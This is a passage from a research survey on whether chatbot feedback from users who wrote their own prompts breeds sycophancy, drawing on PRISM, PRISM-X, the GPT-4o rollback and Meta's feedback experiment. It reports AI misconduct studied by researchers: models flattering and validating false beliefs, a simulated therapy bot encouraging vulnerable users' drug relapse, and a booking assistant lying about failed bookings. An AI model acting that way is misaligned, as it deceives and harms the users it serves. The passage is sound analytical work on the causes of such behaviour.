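The search studies and the flattery studies asked people to judge different things, so their results are compatible. Being the asker plausibly helps a person judge whether an answer addresses what they meant, but makes it harder to judge whether they themselves are right. This fits both the lower agreement on open-ended searches in Wakeling and colleagues' study, where outsiders had more room to misread the request, and the preference for flattery in disputes about conduct and politics. But no experiment has compared the two kinds of judgment in the same people, and the imagined disputes suggest that the harm may come from taking the asker's side rather than from having written the question.

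Many prompts require judging both whether an answer is accurate and whether it helps the asker. A parent who asks why sugar makes a child hyperactive may be planning a birthday party for the next day. Suppose answer A accepts the myth and gives good advice on running a calm party, while answer B only corrects the myth. The parent may choose A for the advice, the agreement or both. An outsider who doesn't know about the party may choose B for its accuracy without realizing that it doesn't help the parent. Each has judged one part of the answer well, but the dataset records only which answer they chose, not which part they judged well.

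Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who asks also rates the answers (author-coupled labelling), but no direct test of this appears to have been published. In the search studies, askers and outsiders judged the same results, but the askers did not hold false beliefs. The flattery experiments involved people with something at stake, but no outsiders rated the same answers.

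A direct test could start with sincere questions that contain a false belief, and pair an answer that agrees with the belief with one that corrects it. The asker, an outsider who holds the same belief and an outsider who rejects it would each judge every pair. The gap between the two outsiders' choices would measure how much people favor answers that match their own beliefs. Comparing the asker with the outsider who shares the belief would then show the added effect of being the asker, including knowing the question's purpose. If the outsider who rejects the belief still often chose the agreeing answer, deference would be one likely reason, though the answers would have to match in length and tone to rule out others.

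The first stage need not be large. If about half of each group chose the agreeing answer, the number of judgments needed from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* would be roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{3.92}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 390 judgments per group, and detecting 5 points would take about 1,570, assuming that each judgment concerns a different question. Testing the whole conjecture would take a second stage. Researchers would fit one reward model to the askers' choices and another to the outsiders' choices on the same pairs, tune a copy of the same language model with each, and compare how often the two tuned models agree with new users who are wrong.

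## Patterns in datasets where people rated answers to their own prompts

Until someone runs such an experiment, the main evidence on how askers judge chatbot answers comes from their existing ratings. Those ratings can help estimate how unevenly groups ask a question and how much the groups disagree about the answers. These two quantities determine how far self-written prompts shift a learned reward.

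PRISM is especially useful because it links each rating to a survey of the person's background and values. Of its 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to have a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. A random selection of these models answered each opening prompt. The researchers told the models to use at most 50 words, so that length would have less influence on the ratings. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Participants rated answers with a slider, and its position was recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they didn't see.

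### Who asks about what

Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, to find out whether different people start different conversations. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics, such as job searches, recipes, religion and abortion. For each topic, they used a regression to estimate how a person's chance of writing about it varied with gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. The regression controlled for whether the conversation was meant to be personal, controversial or about anything.

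About 11% of the coefficients were statistically significant at the 99% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Confounding is possible because who people are partly predicts what they ask. Some of the significant associations may be tiny, since the 11% figure counts them without measuring their size.

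Kirk and colleagues also looked at much smaller clusters of nearly identical prompts, which they call neighbourhoods. In 84% of these, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as mixed in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region as a random group of the same size, allowing for chance. The exceptions included questions about gun laws, mostly from white Americans, and questions about Scottish independence and Brexit from white people in the UK.

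This doesn't contradict the regression, which uses thousands of prompts. The average neighbourhood has only 3.77, too few to show a modest lean towards one group. Together, the 273 neighbourhoods cover about 1,030 prompts, or 13% of the total. The other 87% had no close match written by another participant, so PRISM contains no direct evidence of how a different kind of person would have rated those answers. Positivity may therefore fail for most individual questions even if it holds for broad topics.

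The most important correlation for sycophancy is between the view expressed in the prompt and the rater's own belief, and neither analysis measures it. PRISM's abortion topic includes one prompt in favor of a ban and another describing abortion as a right. People of every age and region may write about abortion, yet each may rate answers only to a prompt that expresses their own view. Likewise, parents who blame sugar for hyperactivity and parents who doubt it would both count as asking about children's diets.

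### Topic, skill and taste

Kirk and colleagues next asked whether different people prefer different models. To rank the models, they imagined a community that uses one model at a time. At each step, the community tries a random challenger and switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the community spends with it.

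The model rankings depended on what people talked about and where they lived. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations on controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Google's PaLM 2 ranked 4 places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked 7 places higher among people in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since the top ten models were nearly tied even in random samples of 100 participants.

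Such differences are hard to interpret because people's topics, the models' skills and people's tastes all affect the result. Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons on recipes and 40% on elections, whoever is asking. If younger people ask about recipes 70% of the time and older people ask about elections 70% of the time, the model's win rates are

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.61 \quad \text{(younger people)}$$

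$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.49 \quad \text{(older people)}$$

The two generations agree completely about each topic, but they seem to have different tastes because they ask about different topics. The same win rates could arise if both generations asked the same questions and younger people liked the model more. A reward model can learn the right scores from the prompt alone in the first case, but not in the second.

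Kirk and colleagues restricted their ranking of the models to 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. This removes broad differences in subject, but some participants could still have asked about recipes and others about elections. They also compared men's and women's average scores for the same model on the same topic, though many of those comparisons involved only a few people. In a further regression on features of the text, refusals lowered an answer's score by about 9 points and line breaks by about 11, but all the features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest came from other sources, such as the substance of the answer or the person rating it.

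### Different people, same prompt and answer

The most direct way to hold the topic fixed is to compare people who happened to type the same prompt. Fourteen participants asked "Does God exist?" with only trivial differences in wording, and half of them were religious. One model answered "yes" to three of them, who scored that answer 71, 17 and 17. Three people are too few to show whether belief explains the gap, but the prompt and the model's skill can't explain it because both were the same.

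PRISM contains 40 cases in which at least two people rated the same answer to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. It also contains 44 cases in which one person received the same answer twice, usually from two versions of a model. Those scores differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1 point. Kirk and colleagues conclude that differences between people persist even when the conversation is the same.

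The contrast between 35 and 6 probably exaggerates differences in taste. In nearly all the repeat cases, both identical answers were replies to the same prompt, so the participant could set both sliders to the same place. A person who saw the answer again a week later would probably be less consistent. Most of the 40 shared cases also seem to be greetings and introductions. Three people who typed "hello" and got the same polite reply from Claude scored it 24, 100 and 1, which is hard to explain as a disagreement about values.

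If everyone had set the slider at random, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores in those 40 cases would have been about 42 points. The real raters agreed only slightly more than random scores would. Some may have used the whole slider while others stayed near the middle, or they may have had different ideas of a perfect greeting.

A person's scores reflect both how they use the rating slider and how well the models served them, and the two are hard to separate. Suppose one participant scores two answers 75 and 70, and another scores two answers 20 and 5. The second may be a harsh rater, or may come from a community whose questions the models answer badly. Adjusting each person's scores to the same average would correct for harsh rating but would also hide poor service. The adjustment made no difference to PRISM's model rankings. Reward models avoid part of the problem because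 they usually learn which answer a person preferred, and a harsh rater can rank answers in the same order as a generous one.

### When one group chooses for another

In the third analysis, Kirk and colleagues examined what happens when a panel drawn from one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the representative US and UK samples, chose the model each panel had rated highest on average, and checked how other people had rated that model. Some panels had between 10 and 100 people from the whole national sample. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

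Small panels were more likely to pick a model with lower average ratings. Panels from a single group tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well. In the United States, panels of white people appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed panels did, but worse for people who were not white. An average over the whole population would not show this loss. No choice satisfied everyone, and even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when American participants saw it alongside three others.

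The result supports recruiting raters who represent the eventual users, but it doesn't show why the panels differed. Men and women might like different answers, or they might ask about different things and favour models that handle those things well. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't separate these explanations. The comparison also gives mixed panels an advantage, because the researchers used ratings from the same few hundred people to choose the models and to judge the choices. Unlike a panel of men, a mixed panel included some of the women whose ratings counted towards the result for women.

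The panels chose between models that were already trained, whereas a developer uses ratings to train a model. Kirk and colleagues did not train models on PRISM ratings until the later study with returning participants.

### Answers that match the user's beliefs

PRISM's analyses provide little evidence about why a person preferred one answer to another. Sharma and colleagues studied this question in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more polite or more authoritative. Two of the features concerned which answer agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated or implied.

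Each feature was scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were about equal. A logistic regression predicted the crowdworkers' choices from all the features at once. Its starting assumption was that each effect was probably close to zero, which pulls the estimates towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger effect. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in comparisons not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

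No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest features, and remained so when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed one of the other features. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone predicted more. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

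A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only about 0.24 in reward score. But if a model starts out equally likely to give two answers that differ only in this feature, tuning at β = 3 would lead it to give the matching answer about 67% of the time.

The feature also covers more than sycophancy. If a user asks for vegetarian dinners, an answer that lists only vegetarian dishes agrees better with the user's stated preferences and is also the better answer. Part of the effect may therefore come from askers recognising answers that gave them what they wanted.

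Who wrote the prompts affects how to read the result. Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, had crowdworkers judge replies to messages the workers had written themselves. If the worker was sincere, the beliefs that GPT-4 attributed to the user were therefore also the beliefs of the person choosing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the raters as choosing as if they had written the requests, which suggests that other people wrote them.

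That makes it impossible to tell self-agreement from deference. A regression that could separate them would need a term for each:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{first answer wins})}{P(\text{second answer wins})} = a\,s + b\,d + \text{other features}$$

Here *s* is +1 if the first answer fits the rater's own belief better and −1 if the second does, and *d* is defined the same way for the view stated in the prompt. When sincere askers rate the answers, *s* and *d* are always equal, so we can estimate only the sum *a* + *b* from the data. If that sum is 0.24, the effect could be all self-agreement, all deference, or any mixture of the two.

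How someone else would rate the answers depends on the mix of self-agreement and deference. For an outsider who rejects the asker's belief, *s* and *d* have opposite signs, so the log-odds of picking the agreeing answer are *b* − *a*. If the effect is all self-agreement, this outsider picks the agreeing answer 44% of the time. If it is all deference, the outsider picks it 56% of the time, as the asker does. A larger sample from the same source would estimate *a* + *b* more precisely but would not narrow this range.

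In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and paired an answer that corrected the user with one that agreed persuasively. Five independent crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception sounded more plausible. This doesn't isolate deference either, because raters were more likely to hold the more plausible misconceptions themselves. The test also didn't include ratings of the same answers by people who had sincerely asked about the misconceptions.

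Bhattacharjee and colleagues later graded whether users seemed open to disagreement, and found that the preference for validating answers was stronger among those who seemed less open. The effect of high stakes differed between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 percentage points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The following explanations for this difference are guesses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose their own questions, so their high-stakes questions may more often be about their own lives. Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid to write messages and had been told that lying isn't helpful, which may have made them more careful with serious subjects.

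### Raters' backgrounds and attitudes

More recent datasets are large enough to compare groups of raters in more detail. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the UK. Each chose a topic, held a conversation of at least three turns with two anonymous models at once, and said which was better. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from Mistral ranked second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

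Their statistical model separates the effects of age, politics and ethnicity from one another, but not from the effect of topic. Participants chose what to talk about, and Petrova and colleagues note that they didn't control task complexity, so the Mistral model might suit younger people's tastes or only their questions. Some groups are also small. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reanalyses these votes for 15 models, lists only 1,392 votes from the smallest ethnic group, or about 13 for each possible pair of models. With so few votes, a win rate for one pair could easily be off by 14 percentage points.

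Individual raters can differ more than the averages for such groups suggest. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to describe how the two answers in each comparison differed, then tested which differences predicted people's choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators disagreed far more about format than about any other feature. Most preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Some preferences also varied with country, gender or politics. If raters disagree mostly about bullet points, confounding could make a reward model favour the wrong layout without making it favour less truthful answers.

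Annotators can express a preference only between answers that differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that standard methods could not learn from PRISM what people with different values prefer, because its candidate answers expressed values that were too similar. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. Participants tended to reject both answers that asserted definite opinions and answers that declined to give any view. These average tendencies could hide a strong effect of participants' own beliefs, since a definite opinion may please the people who share it and annoy everyone else.

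In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a model with an affirmative stance and a model with a critical stance about equally warm on average (3.20 and 3.27). But they rated whichever model shared their own opinion as warmer (r = 0.26) and more persuasive. A dataset that recorded the ratings without the participants' opinions would not have shown this preference.

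Attitudes of this kind may predict ratings better than age or gender. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained language models to predict how individuals would label texts, found that demographic traits had little influence. It cites earlier work in which attitudes to the task's subject mattered more. Labelling a text differs from choosing between answers, but the finding is a reason not to treat demographic balance as a substitute for a balance of beliefs.

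Groups of raters with different attitudes don't always disagree, however. On the social network X, volunteers rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) sorted these raters into left, neutral and right by their past ratings. All three groups rated notes written by a language model more favourably than notes written by people, though the difference was smallest on the right. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all of 24 models as leaning towards Democratic views. More than 10,000 raters judged answers to 30 political questions set by the researchers. According to Stanford's business school, where one of the researchers works, both sides saw nearly all the answers to 18 of those questions as left-leaning.

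People who agree that an answer leans left may still disagree about whether they like it. Few if any of the raters in these two studies had written the question or post they were judging, so the studies show how political views affect people's judgments of text, but not whether writing the prompt strengthens that effect.

### What existing ratings can settle

In the two-group formula, the shift caused by self-written prompts is the gap in who asks multiplied by the gap in preferences. Suppose older people make up 40% of the population but write 50% of the prompts about elections, and are 10 percentage points more likely than younger people to choose a certain answer. The shift is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percentage point. Both gaps were much larger in the earlier sugar example, so the shift there was 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percentage points.

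Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show why we can infer little about beliefs from weak demographic patterns. A dataset like PRISM can provide evidence against large shifts due to recorded traits on topics that many kinds of people ask about, but not against shifts due to unrecorded beliefs or on questions that only believers ask.

Neutral prompts can partly separate self-agreement from deference. "Does God exist?" states no view for the rater to defer to. If religious askers chose "yes" more often than non-religious askers did when both saw the same answers, self-agreement would be the likely explanation, even though everyone was rating answers to their own prompt. PRISM has only seven people in each group, and detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take roughly 390 per group. Chatbot Arena, with its millions of votes, surely contains far more repeated questions, but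 its voters are anonymous, so researchers can't sort them by belief. No similar method isolates deference, because sincere askers share whatever view their own prompts state.

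## Models trained on ratings from the people who asked

Existing ratings show what askers preferred, but not how training on those preferences changes a language model. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tuned models on the PRISM ratings, then had some of the original participants judge those models in September 2025.

### A blind test by the original askers

The 530 people who returned came from 52 countries. Each talked with models about PRISM's three kinds of subject (open, personal and controversial) and a new one, their emotional wellbeing. For each subject they wrote an opening prompt, read answers from four models labelled only with letters, and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

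All four models were versions of Meta's Llama. The *base* model had only Meta's own tuning. Kirk and colleagues tuned the *pooled* model on all participants' PRISM ratings, and the *personalised* model on the same ratings plus a learned code for each person. The *prompted* model had no extra tuning, but received a description of the participant before the conversation. Some descriptions covered only demographics such as age and gender, while others added a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's PRISM conversations and ratings.

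Both tuned models learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. It turns round the tuning formula from the first section, so that an answer's probabilities before and after tuning reveal its reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\text{probability of } y \text{ after tuning}}{\text{probability of } y \text{ before tuning}} + \text{constant}$$

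The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. DPO adjusts the language model until these implied rewards best predict the askers' choices under the Bradley-Terry rule. This should give much the same result as fitting a reward model to those choices and then tuning the language model against it. Kirk and colleagues' settings correspond to β = 2.

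In the personalised model, a person's code is a sequence of ten vectors placed before the prompt as if they were extra words. Each code is a mixture of ten shared components, so training has to learn only ten weights per person. For every comparison, training computes the usual penalty twice, once with the rater's own code and once with a generic code, and minimises the average. The rater's code teaches the model what that person likes, while the generic code teaches it what people like in general, which it can use for someone new.

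| Model | Share of first-turn choices | Rating compared with base | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | 355 characters |
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | 355 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | 262 characters |

If participants had chosen at random, each model would have received 25% of first-turn choices. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the actual shares mean the pooled model would beat the base model about 56% of the time, and the personalised model would beat the pooled one about 53% of the time. After the full conversations, the personalised model's ratings were only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's on the 100-point scale, and participants' rankings showed no significant difference between the two. Both tuned models kept their advantage over the base model when people talked about their emotional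 wellbeing, although neither had been trained on such conversations.

### What the tuning changed

Much of the tuned models' advantage was associated with longer answers. Kirk and colleagues told every model to use about 50 words, but the tuned models wrote more than the others. An extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by about 57%. After adjustment for length, the odds of choosing the pooled model's first answer fell from 1.31 to 1.02 times those for the base model, which is no detectable advantage. For the personalised model, the ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.14. Both tuned models still led by about 3 points in the ratings of whole conversations.

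This adjustment may remove too much, since people may prefer a longer answer for its useful content. A preference for length also doesn't depend on having asked the question. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier work in which human raters in general confused length with quality.

They also had GPT-5.4 score each conversation for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Compared with the base and prompted models combined, the two tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher for specificity. The prompted model scored lowest on all three, so the increase over the base model alone was smaller. Sycophancy stayed fairly low, averaging 3.09 for the personalised model. The sycophancy score covers flattery and avoidance of disagreement as well as excessive agreement, so the increase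 doesn't show that the tuned models endorsed more false beliefs.

With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 higher for each point of sycophancy, and 1.11 higher for each point of relationship-seeking. Participants rated the tuned models about 6.9 points higher than the other two on average. Multiplying each trait's figure by the change in that trait gives a rough estimate of its contribution, which is about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These estimates rely on correlations, and the traits overlap, but they suggest that the models learned more from the askers' ratings about giving concrete, relevant answers than about flattery.

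Sycophancy also built up during conversations. When a user's message scored 1 point higher for sycophancy, the model's next reply scored about 0.15 points higher, and a more sycophantic reply predicted a slightly more sycophantic message from the user. Askers who rate whole conversations are therefore rating answers that were partly shaped by how they wrote.

### Prompts that sort people

The small margin between the pooled and personalised models is surprising, because the pooled model learned from people in dozens of countries who often wanted different things. Kirk and colleagues remark that different kinds of people tend to ask different questions. This may explain the small margin, since the pooled model could then learn many preferences from the questions alone.

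In the theory's two-group example, a model personalised for someone in group A should learn a lead of 2.20 points for answer 1. A pooled model learns a lead of 1.27 if group A writes 80% of the prompts and 1.90 if it writes 95%, so in the second case a personal code adds little. Kirk and colleagues note that returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same style as before, which would have helped the pooled model in this way.

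Other explanations fit equally well. Most people may want the same things from a 50-word answer. The codes may also have been too crude, since PRISM collected fewer than 50 ratings per person on average. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still represented them. Researchers could test the sorting explanation by having participants judge answers to prompts written by very different people. If that explanation is correct, the pooled model should then fall further behind the personalised one.

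PRISM-X gives good evidence that tuning on askers' ratings changed the models, because the tuned models and the base model had the same starting point. It doesn't show whether it mattered that the ratings came from askers, because Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on outsiders' ratings of the same prompts and answers. The base model can't serve as that comparison, because Meta's earlier tuning also used ratings from annotators who wrote the prompts. The final judges were askers too, so a model tuned on outsiders' ratings might have corrected more mistakes and still been rated lower.

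### When the prompt reveals a weakness

A model that learns to match its style to the person asking can also learn to exploit that person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved of encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves. It encouraged their plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

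A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters who rates the answers. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and prefer the encouraging answer with probability 0.9, while everyone else prefers it with probability 0.1. If raters drawn from the whole population judge the answers to a vulnerable user's message, the encouraging answer wins 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6% of the time and scores about 2.0 points lower than the alternative. If vulnerable users rate the answers to their own messages, it wins 90% of the time and scores 2.2 points higher.

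Williams and colleagues make the same argument in words. A model usually knows nothing about the outside annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. Their one exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and when a second model filtered these lies out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect these behaviours, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

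The results of these experiments depend entirely on how the researchers simulated the users. They specified that some users would reward harmful answers, so the results show what training does with such ratings, not how often real people give them. They also did not test outside raters in the same settings. Their models, which had at most 27 billion parameters, are now old. Later evidence from real products is less controlled but involves real users.

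### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said the company regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models.

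In a longer explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

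The earlier sugar example shows how a second signal can cancel such a check. Suppose the main reward has a gap of −0.41, so that it favours correcting the parent, and the thumbs signal has a gap of +1.24. If developers add the thumbs signal with weight *w*, the combined gap is

$$-0.41 + 1.24\,w$$

which turns positive once *w* exceeds about one third. In this simple case, the covariance theorem then implies that tuning makes the model agree more often. Neither signal has to change, and the developers may see no fault in either one alone.

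OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs data contributed. Pretraining probably didn't cause the sudden change, since OpenAI describes these updates as new rounds of training on top of a pretrained model. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2023 check that did not find sycophancy in OpenAI's pretrained models, although an earlier study had found it in another developer's.

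OpenAI's tests before release help explain why it missed the problem. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. They were judging answers to their own prompts, so any preference for agreement could have influenced both the training signal and the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' ratings and released it. The experts had also been chatting with the model, which suggests that people can notice such a change even in answers to their own prompts. But they had experience designing model behaviour and were looking for faults, whereas most users wanted help with something.

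*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the view of John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Schulman called the choice between the same person and a different one "important and understudied". This is an informed opinion, but he gave no data for it. Lambert's more general explanation is that a reward model fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably too easy to exploit. Lambert argues that training on several rewards at once tends to improve whichever is easiest to raise. That could also happen with ratings from people who didn't write the prompts.

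OpenAI promised in April to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say that it would stop training on user feedback. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, reports that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Measuring satisfaction later should help when users come to regret an answer, but it does less for errors they never discover. For example, a parent who still blames sugar a year later may remain satisfied with the answer that confirmed that belief.

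### What Meta learned from hearts

Meta published a fuller experiment on product feedback, in which Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They varied only how heavily they weighted a reward model fitted to users' "Love" reactions, and kept the weights on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

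| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts per reply | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because Meta randomised the users and changed only one weight, the experiment clearly shows that training on askers' reactions changed the model and that later askers reacted more warmly. The answers became more cheerful, but their average length changed by at most 2%. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average scores had predicted changes in the rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95.

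More hearts did not always mean better answers. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The most heavily tuned version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user's message made no sense. The hearts-based reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals and seemed poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If a parent asked about sugar, it would probably reward a warm tone more than accuracy.

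The data for the helpfulness score came from expert annotators and closely resembled Llama 3's main preference data, which were also author-coupled. The fall in helpfulness therefore may not reflect a disagreement between askers and outsiders. It could reflect other differences between the two groups, since the annotators were paid, followed guidelines and had to choose between answers, while the users reacted when they felt like it. Han and colleagues also point out that some trade-off is expected whenever a third goal competes for the same amount of tuning. They did not measure how often the models agreed with mistaken users.

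### Who clicks, and on which conversations

The goodbyes show a problem that would remain even if askers judged every answer perfectly. A heart requires two things:

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{user likes the reply}) \times P(\text{user clicks, given that they like it})$$

Suppose users like half of ordinary replies and half of farewells, but click the heart on 0.2% of the ordinary replies they like and 0.4% of the farewells they like. Farewells then get twice as many hearts per reply, although users like them no better. A reward model fitted to hearts can't separate how often users like a reply from how often they click the heart when they do, because every reply without a heart is a negative example in Meta's training data. Even the most heavily tuned version received hearts on only about 128 of every 100,000 replies, and many of the rest must have satisfied the people who read them.

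Where a product also collects complaints, selection can work in the opposite direction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people mostly leave feedback when something has delighted them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. It cites one deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, although the estimated share of good answers was 83%. If every good answer had the same chance of receiving feedback, a bad answer would need to be about 9.5 times as likely to receive it to produce that gap:

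$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.17 \times 9.5} \approx 0.34$$

This kind of bias does little harm if it affects all topics and answers alike, since the better answer still gets the better feedback. It matters more when people click for different reasons in different conversations. Lambert notes that frustration explains most thumbs-down clicks, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. OpenAI considers the thumbs-down often useful because it usually means something went wrong.

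*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week of December 2025, for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated conversations with such signs more favourably, and the study warns against carelessly training preference models on those ratings. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe signs, compared with under 1% of those about software. When the risk was to users' beliefs, the assistant had most often validated what they already thought. Users usually sought that validation, and most of those who acted on a distorted belief expressed no regret.

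Only 0.076% of the Claude conversations carried a risk of severely distorted beliefs. That is well below the 2% of users who were vulnerable in Williams and colleagues' simulation, though they saw little sign of the effect fading as the vulnerable group shrank. The Claude data show approval and possible harm occurring together among real users, which the simulation had only assumed, but they don't show that training on ratings caused any of these conversations. We also don't know how outsiders would have rated them.

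In product data, users choose which replies to rate, and those replies answer their own questions. These are separate problems. Making every user rate every reply would remove the selection, but the parent would still be judging an answer about the parent's own belief. Selection can also affect ratings by strangers, if they choose which answers to rate. PRISM-X largely avoids selection within conversations because participants had to judge all four models, but only about a third of the original participants came back.

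### When users explain what went wrong

A thumb or a heart records approval without a reason. Many users give a reason in their next message, by correcting the assistant or rephrasing the request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much such messages help. Using 1,000 critical messages from real conversations, the study had two models revise the criticised answers with and without seeing the criticism. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the criticism and in 70% when it did not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

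Another language model then compared the two revisions without seeing the criticism, much as an outside rater would. When only the informed revision had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Some of the remaining cases were ties, but the judge still often missed what the user had cared about. A company that replaced its users' feedback with such a judge would lose that information.

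The evidence for these results is strongest when the user is right. In the real conversations, a revision counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken. Human checks also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these cases (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they planted known errors in good answers and simulated a user who pointed them out and was, by design, always right. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one, and human checks agreed well with those verdicts.

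Even a justified complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Before the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to select the complaints that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, which kept only 47.9% of them. In one of their examples of a complaint to exclude, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model trained on that complaint could start leaving cheese out of pasta recipes for everyone.

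## Ways of collecting ratings that weaken the link

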